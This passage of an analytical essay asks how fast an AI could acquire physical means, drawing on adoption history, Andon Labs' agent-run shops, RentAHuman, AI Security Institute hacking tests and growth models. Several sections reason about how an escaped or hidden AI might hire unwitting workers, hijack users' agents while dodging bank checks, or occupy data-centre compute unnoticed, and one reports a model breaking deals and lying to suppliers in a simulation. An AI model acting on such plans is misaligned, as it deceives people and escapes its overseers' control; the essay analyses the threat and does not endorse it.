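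Solar power and electric cars took much longer to spread than the internet, as we would expect of physical goods if the resource objection were right. 4G also needs masts, cables and radio equipment, but it spread quickly because phone companies already had sites, customers and staff, and could replace the equipment at existing masts. An AI could get its designs into use fastest if they fitted machines that people already owned.

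### First use and deep use of AI

People have taken up AI much faster than they took up most of these technologies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it reported 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population. But this count doesn't distinguish someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week from a company that has reorganised its business around AI.

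Many people use generative AI, but it assists only a small share of work. In slides based on his Knight First Amendment Institute essay with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan cites an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The same estimate puts the gain in labour productivity at between about 0.1 and 0.9 per cent, which amounts to assuming that people get a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI. Those figures came from a 2024 survey. When the same economists repeated the survey in August 2025, about 55 per cent of adults were using generative AI, and it assisted nearly 6 per cent of work hours.

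Use of AI at work was growing quickly but from a low level. Electric motors were at a similar stage in 1900, though the comparison may make AI's spread look slower than it is. Factory owners had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a software company can change how an AI works for all its customers at once.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a clear example of this. OpenAI already offered models that reasoned at length before they answered, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their release. GPT-5 chose automatically when to reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that within days the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day rose from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and among subscribers to the cheapest paid plan from 7 to 24 per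 cent. People had ignored the better models largely because they had to select them from a menu. Better product design can remove that kind of obstacle quickly, but it can do little about a hospital's legal duties or a factory's old machinery.

### A bomber an hour

Governments can also shorten these delays by deciding that something is urgent. In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 new military aircraft. During the war every American car maker switched its workers and factories to military production, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*. The most famous conversion was at Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford built the B-24, a four-engine bomber.

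Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, planned the factory in one night in January 1941. He describes in his memoir, reproduced in Strategos' *Willow Run*, how he sat in a hotel room until about four in the morning, putting the stages of assembly in order. He then sketched a mile-long plant that could finish a bomber every hour. The dates and figures below come from a *Chronology* of the project and a local newspaper history by Sherman.

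| Date | Months since building began | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| April 1941 | 0 | Ford breaks ground |
| June 1942 | 14 | 22,435 workers, no finished bombers |
| September 1942 | 17 | First bomber |
| January 1943 | 21 | 31 bombers in the month |
| June 1943 | 26 | 190 bombers in the month, 42,506 workers |
| March 1944 | 35 | 453 bombers in the month, about one per working hour |

Sorensen was right about how fast Willow Run could work, but the plant took more than three years from his sketch to reach that speed. He later wrote that it had come through on schedule, though the Army Air Forces had confronted Ford in August 1943 about repeatedly missing production targets.

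Bad planning caused some of the delay. According to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*, officials and Ford managers assumed that workers would commute to the plant, but many needed to move nearby. By August 1942 conditions were so bad that the police evicted workers who were camping near the plant. The first public housing for workers didn't open until February 1943. A better planner would have foreseen the housing shortage, but would still have needed building materials, which the government was rationing.

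Other delays had less to do with Ford's planning. The Army changed the bomber's design eight times between September 1940 and December 1941, and kept changing it after production had started. Tens of thousands of people also had to learn new jobs. The plant produced well over twice as many bombers in March 1944 as in June 1943, when its workforce was at its largest. Part of the increase came from moving work to other companies, but much of it probably came from practice and better tools. For example, aircraft makers normally shaped parts with soft metal dies, and Ford replaced these with steel dies, which lasted longer and were more precise.

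Ford's Willow Run plant made 8,685 bombers before it closed in June 1945. Another company had already designed and flown the aircraft, and Ford had decades of experience in mass production. The government financed the plant and promised to buy its output. In February 1942 it also stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed workers and steel, and two months later it banned non-essential construction. An AI might be able to match Ford's engineering, but it could get this much help only from a government that wanted it to succeed.

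### A few factories or a whole economy

The 45-year average is a bad guide to how long a single planner would need. It covers 166 countries, many of them poor, and measures how long inventions from anywhere in the world took to reach them. An AI could choose to work in the country where suppliers and customers were most willing to deal with it. It also wouldn't have to persuade other factory owners to copy it.

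Single projects give a better idea of the time involved. Willow Run produced its first bomber 17 months after construction began, and TSMC took more than three years to start large-scale production in Arizona. The Science Museum's engine took six years, mostly spent raising money and reorganising the project. The museum had a working engine within 18 months of ordering the parts in June 1990. A small motor workshop in a leased building could probably start within a few months. All these projects had money and legal standing, and most had powerful supporters, so an AI in hiding would probably take longer.

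Even a single planner depends on how far other technologies have already spread. Ford could build bombers because other companies already made aluminium, machine tools and electricity in large quantities. If an AI needed robots that could do all the work of human mechanics, and only a few companies made them, it would have to build a robot industry itself or wait for those companies to expand. The spread of automation therefore determines which machines an AI can buy, rent or steal, even when it only wants one factory.

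The size of the goal also matters. An AI needs a workshop and some suppliers to make motors, but to do without people altogether it would also need machines that run mines, power stations and chip factories and repair one another. This larger goal is much closer to changing a whole economy, so the long delays in the historical data are more relevant to it, though a single owner might still take less time.

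### Does slow adoption only delay things?

Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity to argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers develop new methods, companies turn these into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In their newsletter, they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

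One reply is that all this only postpones the result. American factories did switch to electricity, and most countries did eventually get cars and telephones. If AI becomes useful enough, companies that adopt it will take business from those that refuse. So someone worried about what a superintelligence could do with an automated economy might conclude that the danger is only delayed.

We can't tell from the adoption data whether this reply is right, because Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their data can show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how many promising ones never did. Supersonic airliners, for example, worked well enough to carry passengers from 1976 to 2003, but they were noisy and expensive, and only a few airlines flew them. Useful technologies can also stall for decades when people refuse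 to accept them, as nuclear power has in several countries.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption would slow the improvement of AI as well as postpone its effects. Developers have used up most of what AI can learn from the internet, he says, so it now has to learn by doing real work, which people may be slow to give it. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to find out on real roads what could go wrong. The argument is good for driving and perhaps for running factories, but it is weaker for programming and mathematics, where an AI can practise on a computer and check its own answers.

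A delay could also help by giving governments time to change the rules and developers time to learn how to control their systems. But companies would be installing robots throughout the delay, adding to the machinery that a hostile system could try to take over.

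## What AI agents have done with money, computers and hired people

Since 2025, companies have been giving AI agents shops, bank cards and human staff. An *agent* here is a language model that has tools such as email and a web browser and can work on a task for days without new instructions. The record of these agents shows what current systems do with limited means, though none of them is a superintelligence.

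### Shops with an AI in charge

Most of the real trading experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI safety by putting agents in charge of businesses. It began with a small shop in the office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Willison quotes the agent's instructions in *Project Vend*. They told it to make a profit and warned that it would be bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

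The first agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025 and lost roughly a fifth of its money. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also didn't take a customer's offer of \$100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost about \$15 online.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which probably helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds.

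People still stocked the shelves and checked every purchase, because Anthropic hadn't given Claudius any way to pay. People also stopped the two agents from agreeing to an onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested another machine and talked it into giving away all its stock.

In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI at running the office vending machine. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his view that agents do best in simple businesses. By then, Andon Labs had moved on to harder businesses.

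| Business | Period | Starting funds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic office shop, phase one | About a month in spring 2025 | About \$1,000 | Under \$800 left |
| Anthropic office shops, phase two | Second half of 2025 | Continued from phase one | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April to September 2026 | \$100,000 | \$60,000 left |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Mid-April to mid-May 2026 | Just over \$21,000 | \$5,700 in sales, under \$5,000 left |

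Andon Market is a gift shop run by Luna, an agent based on Claude. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers and little that anyone would need. The shop was taking in far less than it spent on *tokens*, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. It had lost about \$8,000 a month, including some of the cost of opening. At that rate, the remaining \$60,000 would last less than eight months, and the lease runs for three years.

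The Stockholm café started better. Its agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in more than \$4,000 in its first 14 days. A few weeks later, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted that much of the budget had gone on one-time costs, so the café might still become profitable. By November, it still hadn't. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and token costs that often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Even at \$10 a purchase, the café would take in less than \$100 a day, which probably wouldn't pay one barista.

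The agents' mistakes are better evidence of their ability than their financial results are. Nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager, many new cafés lose money too, and press coverage brought in customers that an ordinary newcomer wouldn't have had. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins as well. On some days it failed to order bread, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

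Mona did less with more, and the cause may be easy to fix. Andon Labs thinks Mona bought the same things again because old orders had dropped out of the limited amount of text the model could consider at once. Another Andon agent, which bought supplies for a Fortune conference, lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. Claudius improved when it got proper records, and Mona might too. But good records wouldn't have helped Luna work out what people in San Francisco wanted to buy.

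### A simulated year of trading

Agents do much better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, also made by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and deals with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The agent starts with \$500, and each model's score is its average over five runs. The best scores rose from about \$5,500 in November 2025 to about \$8,000 in February 2026.

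The newest result comes from a version in which models compete against each other, so it isn't directly comparable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of \$11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. It did this partly by breaking 11 agreements with its competitors and lying to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). In a real trade, competitors and suppliers would remember this the following year.

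If Claude Opus 5 also began with \$500, its balance grew more than 22-fold in a year, or about 30 per cent a month, one of the faster rates in the earlier growth table. But a vending machine has a fixed number of slots, and the agent couldn't spend its profits on a second machine. It earned about \$29 a day, and at that rate its balance would grow by less than 6 per cent a month the next year.

Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about \$63,000 in the one-player version, which still left plenty of room for better planning. But the simulation leaves out most of what went wrong in the real shops. The program creates the customers, and there is no barista to pay on days when nobody comes in.

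### Hiring people

Luna and Mona both found staff through ordinary job advertisements. Mona advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected applicants with too little experience of specialty coffee, and hired two baristas. Luna hired two full-time shop workers, but they legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. After one was late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) says Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written itself.

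The workers also make up for some of the agent's weaknesses. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something at the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI held a checklist. He still thinks Luna is a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

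RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for single tasks. Software can post a job, called a bounty, and choose a worker without anyone opening a browser. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own figure for sign-ups, more than 776,000 people.

Far fewer people seem to have done any work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. The people or programs that posted them had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those listed no worker. A poster can close a bounty by hand, so some of this work may have been done without a record, or not done at all. One of the researchers applied for a small task and did it, but was never accepted or paid. A WIRED reporter who offered his time for \$5 an hour got no offers and earned nothing in two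 days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

Most of the employers may not have been AIs either. Only 99 of the 303 bounties came through the channels meant for software, which people can also use. The number of automated posts was at least 99, because a program can also operate the ordinary website.

These figures come from the site's first two weeks, and it may be busier now. On its page at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the company mentions data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat, but these are the company's own examples and don't show how often a hired person finishes the job.

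The platform had far more workers than jobs. It had already reported 539,000 registered workers, or about 1,800 for each bounty. The median bounty attracted 29 applications and paid \$25 a worker, so an agent with some money could probably find somebody to deliver a parcel or photograph a building. It would also attract little suspicion, because workers couldn't tell who was employing them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel. Recruits who don't know they are working for an AI can't report it, which weakens one of the main objections to Karnofsky's story about human allies. But a motor factory needs machinists who turn up every day, and this record contains no evidence that an agent could employ them without a company behind it.

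### Spending on a user's behalf

An agent doesn't need a legal identity of its own if it can use someone else's. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying \$20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta sells a competing agent, Muse. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

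These figures count accounts, and many people may never let the agent buy anything. Still, access has widened quickly. In December 2025 Anthropic required Claudius to ask a person before making a payment. Luna had a corporate credit card by April 2026, and by the end of that year anyone with a cheap subscription could connect an agent to their own accounts.

If 10 million users each let an agent spend \$100, the agents could spend \$1 billion together. The AI in the earlier growth table needed years to earn that much. An AI that controlled all the agents couldn't simply pool the money, because users would see strange purchases on their statements and banks would see millions of payments to the same payee. But it would start with the users' real names, old accounts and good credit histories, which an escaped AI lacks.

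### Breaking into computers

The strongest recent evidence that an agent can take resources for itself comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds imitation company networks for AI systems to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), it reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, with no human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was \$168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

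The institute had hardened the network and hadn't planted a way in. But it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than intended. In a real company, security staff might notice an intruder and shut it out. Anthropic, Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during other tests in 2026.

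The attack cost \$168, while Luna spent \$40,000 without making a profit. In hacking, ability replaced money and labour, since breaking into a hardened network would normally take skilled people a long time. But the \$168 doesn't cover everything the attack needed, because GPT-6.2 Astra ran on computers that other people owned and could switch off. It would also gain little computing power from an ordinary company's network, because office machines can't run a model of that size. To run many copies of itself, it would have to get into a data centre full of specialised chips and stay there without the owners noticing the missing capacity.

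### Cheaper AI and larger bills

If the "do more with less" argument is right, the same result should need fewer means over time. Researchers can test this in AI by fixing a level of performance and tracking the cost of reaching it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* did this with a broad test of knowledge. Processing a million tokens with a model that matched GPT-3.5 on the test cost \$20 in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024, nearly 300 times less.

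Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

Training a model to a given standard has also become cheaper. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing required about every eight months, with a plausible range from 5 to 14. If a model needs an amount $C_0$ of computing today, then after $t$ months an equally good one needs

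$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}.$$

After three years, a training run needs about a twenty-third as much computing. If the computing originally cost \$100 million, it would then cost about \$4.4 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

A shortage of means can encourage such savings. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited access to the best American chips, and in December 2024 it reported training a model close to the leading ones with about \$5.6 million of computing. That figure leaves out its earlier experiments, and the 2,048 chips used in the final run would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. DeepSeek worked with less than its American rivals had, but it still needed far more than a rented server.

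The savings may also be much smaller than the headline rate suggests for an AI with little hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tested many improvements made since 2012 and found that most helped small models only modestly. The largest gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing used.

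Total spending rose over the same period. *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* (Stan, 2026) describes companies struggling with the cost of AI. If both figures in the title refer to the same customers, they used 150 times as many tokens (3 ÷ 0.02). According to an Epoch AI study, the cost of the largest training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together raised their capital spending from about \$230 billion in 2024 to around \$400 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres.

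The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the same pattern with coal in 1865. More efficient steam engines made coal useful for more purposes, so Britain burned more of it. AI developers likewise spent their savings on larger models and longer answers, because a better model was worth more to them than a cheaper one.

Bills rose because developers kept raising their goals, not because efficiency failed. An AI whose goal stayed the same could wait for the price to fall. If it had \$10,000 and needed \$1 million of computing, and the price fell tenfold each year, it could afford the computing in two years. But many goals depend on doing better than somebody else, and competitors get cheaper AI too. An agent that waits two years to break into a well-protected company may face a defender with a much better model.

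Cheaper computing also leaves a business's other costs unchanged. If Mona's tokens were free, the café would still have to pay its baristas and rent out of the revenue from fewer than ten purchases a day.

### Means given and means won

Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated Andon Market, but Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff, pays for the computing and gave Luna a board of advisers to consult. Luna writes in *On Running a Real Business* that its own contributions include relationships with local artists, consignment agreements and a book club. The consignment agreements are a modest example of doing more with less, because the shop gets stock without paying for it in advance.

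Mona raised some money without relying on passing customers. One man paid \$952 for 300 coffee vouchers to give away, and a start-up paid \$317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Together, these payments equal about 6 per cent of what Andon Labs gave the café. The voucher money was payment in advance for coffees the café still had to make.

None of the real shops has bootstrapped yet. The office machines came closest because they made enough to keep trading, but Anthropic chose to open the new branches and supplied the premises. An agent has turned a small sum into a much larger one only in simulation, where it could spend the profit only on more snacks. In the computer break-ins, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a network that nobody had meant to give it, although its testers had paid for the computing and left it with some extra access.

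People have given agents means much faster than agents have earned them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to extend trust more slowly. Andon Labs gave Luna \$100,000 about four months after reporters had talked its vending machine into giving everything away. That is a weak counterexample, because the company studies how AI fails and had good reasons to do it. The millions of people who set up a Muse account within weeks of its launch are a stronger one, because they weren't running an experiment.

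## Models and forecasts of an economy run by machines

Companies have begun to put AI agents in charge of shops and may eventually do the same with factories and mines. No economy has run that way, so the evidence about how fast one could grow comes from mathematical models and expert forecasts. These models and forecasts matter to this dispute because an AI that controlled such an economy could make nearly all the means it needed.

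### What a hundred times more thinking is worth

Economists have a standard formula for how far a shortage of one input holds back the others. Let $A$ be the amount of AI labour and $K$ the amount of physical means, such as machines and materials. If both count equally, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 A^{\rho} + \tfrac12 K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

The number $\sigma$ is the *elasticity of substitution*. The inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y=\sqrt{AK}$.

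Suppose $A$ and $K$ both start at 1, so that output is also 1, and then AI labour rises to 100 while physical means stay the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and output rises to

$$\frac{1}{0.5/100+0.5} \approx 1.98.$$

If the elasticity is 2, then $\rho$ is 0.5 and output rises to $(0.5\times10+0.5)^2$, or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output when $A$ = 100 | Output when $A$ = 10,000 | Highest possible output |
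|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

The second hundredfold increase in AI labour adds only about 1 per cent to output if the elasticity is 0.5, but multiplies output more than 80 times if it is 2. People who accept the resource objection in effect assume a low elasticity, while those who accept the "do more with less" argument assume a high one.

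The elasticity can also change. If an AI finds a way to make motors with half as much copper, the old formula no longer describes its factory. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that economists tend to find higher elasticities when they measure over longer periods. One explanation is that people need time to invent methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful. An AI that invented such methods quickly might raise the elasticity sooner.

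### Weak links

A real economy has thousands of tasks, not two inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which makes each task a *weak link*. Even with an infinite supply of everything else, the scarcest task limits total output. For example, if software makes up 2 per cent of an economy and the elasticity is 0.5, infinite software would raise output by only about 2 per cent.

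The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti first applied this model to American growth since 1950. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. If machines had improved but done only the tasks already automated in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. The weakest part of this work is the list of automated tasks, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

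They then projected the model forward in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until incomes become infinite in about 2060, which means only that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. In both projections, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

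Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the much larger effects that AI companies expect. That seems right, and the next question is how quickly the weak links would disappear. A superintelligence could by definition do almost any mental task, so the remaining weak links would be mostly physical. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of how quickly those links disappear on decades when no such system existed.

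### Would a shortage of computers stop software from improving itself?

Computing power may be a weak link in AI research. An AI might improve its own algorithms, use the better ones to do more research, and so become far more capable without new hardware. But researchers usually have to test an algorithm by training a model with it, which takes a lot of computing.

Computing capacity can't grow much at short notice. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, should take four or five years.

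In the formula, let $A$ be AI research labour, $K$ the computers available for experiments and $Y$ the speed of progress. Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Estimates from other parts of the economy give a maximum of between 2 and about 100 times today's speed.

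Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI. Economists made them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but with AI it could change by a factor of thousands. They also measured the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one.

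Forethought's best argument is that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same computers. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the most advanced models, which keep growing. But progress in algorithms doesn't seem to have slowed over the past decade, even though the number of experiments the world can run at that scale has fallen. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

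Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more computing per researcher. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research labour would make progress about 35 times as fast in the equal-weight formula.

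They then counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, instead of computing itself. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value were zero, extra researchers would add nothing.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that computing grew rapidly throughout the period that researchers use for such estimates, so they may be crediting better software with progress that partly came from more hardware.

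Copies of an AI may also duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery. A million copies would have to divide the work well to achieve much more than a thousand would.

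Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that automating AI research would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would then keep accelerating for a while. A considerable early gain seems likely even if computing power is a bottleneck. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour still multiplies output by six. But these estimates assume a leading developer with its own data centres. An AI on a rented server would reach the limit of its hardware much sooner.

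### When machines can make machines

All these calculations hold physical means fixed. If $A$ and $K$ both rise to 100, output rises to 100 whatever the elasticity is. Weak links therefore stop limiting growth if machines can make more of every input, including workers. Trammell and Korinek similarly find from economic theory that machines able to make more machines would dramatically raise the growth rate, whereas automated research alone might not.

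Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of how fast an economy run by machines could grow. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how quickly industry could build a copy of itself if AI could do all human work, using robots for the physical part, and technology otherwise stayed the same.

Binder used the American government's *input-output tables* for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of accounting in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points.

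A single machine shows how the calculation works. Suppose a machine worth \$1 million makes \$700,000 of new machinery a year after paying for its materials, and \$200,000 of that replaces what has worn out. The remaining \$500,000 is half a new machine, so ten machines become fifteen within a year. With hundreds of industries, growth also has to stay in balance, because extra machine tools are useless without extra steel. The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest rate $g$ at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything. At that rate,

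$$x = Mx + Dx + gBx,$$

where $x$ lists the industries' outputs, $Mx$ is the materials they use up, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment and $gBx$ is new equipment. Output then doubles every $\ln 2/g$ years.

The industries in Binder's model need their inputs in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero. This assumption is stricter than Jones and Tonetti's, but the economy in his model still grows quickly because it can make more of whatever it lacks.

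His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds complications one at a time. These doubling times follow from its growth rates.

| Added to the model | Years to double, with equipment used as now | Years to double, with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 |
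| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's main estimates of the economy's doubling time, about one year, or well under two with delays, assume that it reinvests everything. He expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high, and calculates that output would double every 20 months if they reinvested half. The cost of robots matters more than he suggests. In the series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if equipment is used as it is now, although he says such an increase wouldn't slow growth significantly.

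Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes too little machinery. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output, but 17 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the changeover, with a planner who directs investment and keeps consumption at its present level. Utilities, mainly electricity, take about four years to double and another two to double again. If factories run day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

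### How much money the loop needs

Binder also considers investors who build a separate automated sector inside the ordinary economy. Suppose they invest a share $f$ of national income each year, the sector grows at rate $g$, and producing a dollar of output a year takes $k$ dollars of equipment and buildings. The sector then matches the rest of the economy after

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{gk}{f}\right)\ \text{years}.$$

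Investing 13 per cent of national income, roughly what Americans now put into buildings and equipment, doubles total output in about five years. Investing 0.1 per cent doubles it in about twelve. Starting with 130 times less investment therefore delays the doubling by only about seven years, which is good evidence that the disadvantage of a poor start is temporary.

But 0.1 per cent of American income is about \$30 billion a year. An AI that began with \$10,000 and doubled it every 1.2 years, growing it by about 5 per cent a month, would need about 20 years to reach \$1 billion. It also couldn't start the loop with \$10,000, because the self-copying machines in Binder's model include steelworks, power stations and chip factories, and no small part of that system can reproduce itself. The AI would first have to earn, borrow or steal much more capital.

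### What the model leaves out

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* think advanced chips could be a bottleneck because chip factories are complex and slow to expand. The tables it uses may hide the problem by combining chips with simpler electronics. Binder doubts that chips would be a bottleneck, because making them takes only a small share of the economy's equipment, but he accepts that he could have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. He also treats the United States as a closed economy, although it gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan.

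Binder has better answers on raw materials. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so the economy could afford much more expensive metals. Oil would run short once the economy had grown several times over. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods. People don't want a new car every other day, so demand could limit an economy that serves consumers. But governments might want weapons, and a lack of buyers wouldn't stop an AI that controlled the factories and wanted more means, because it could use the output itself.

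In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Someone who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables show what factories need from one another, not whether AI will learn to run them or whether people will let it.

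### The twentieth task

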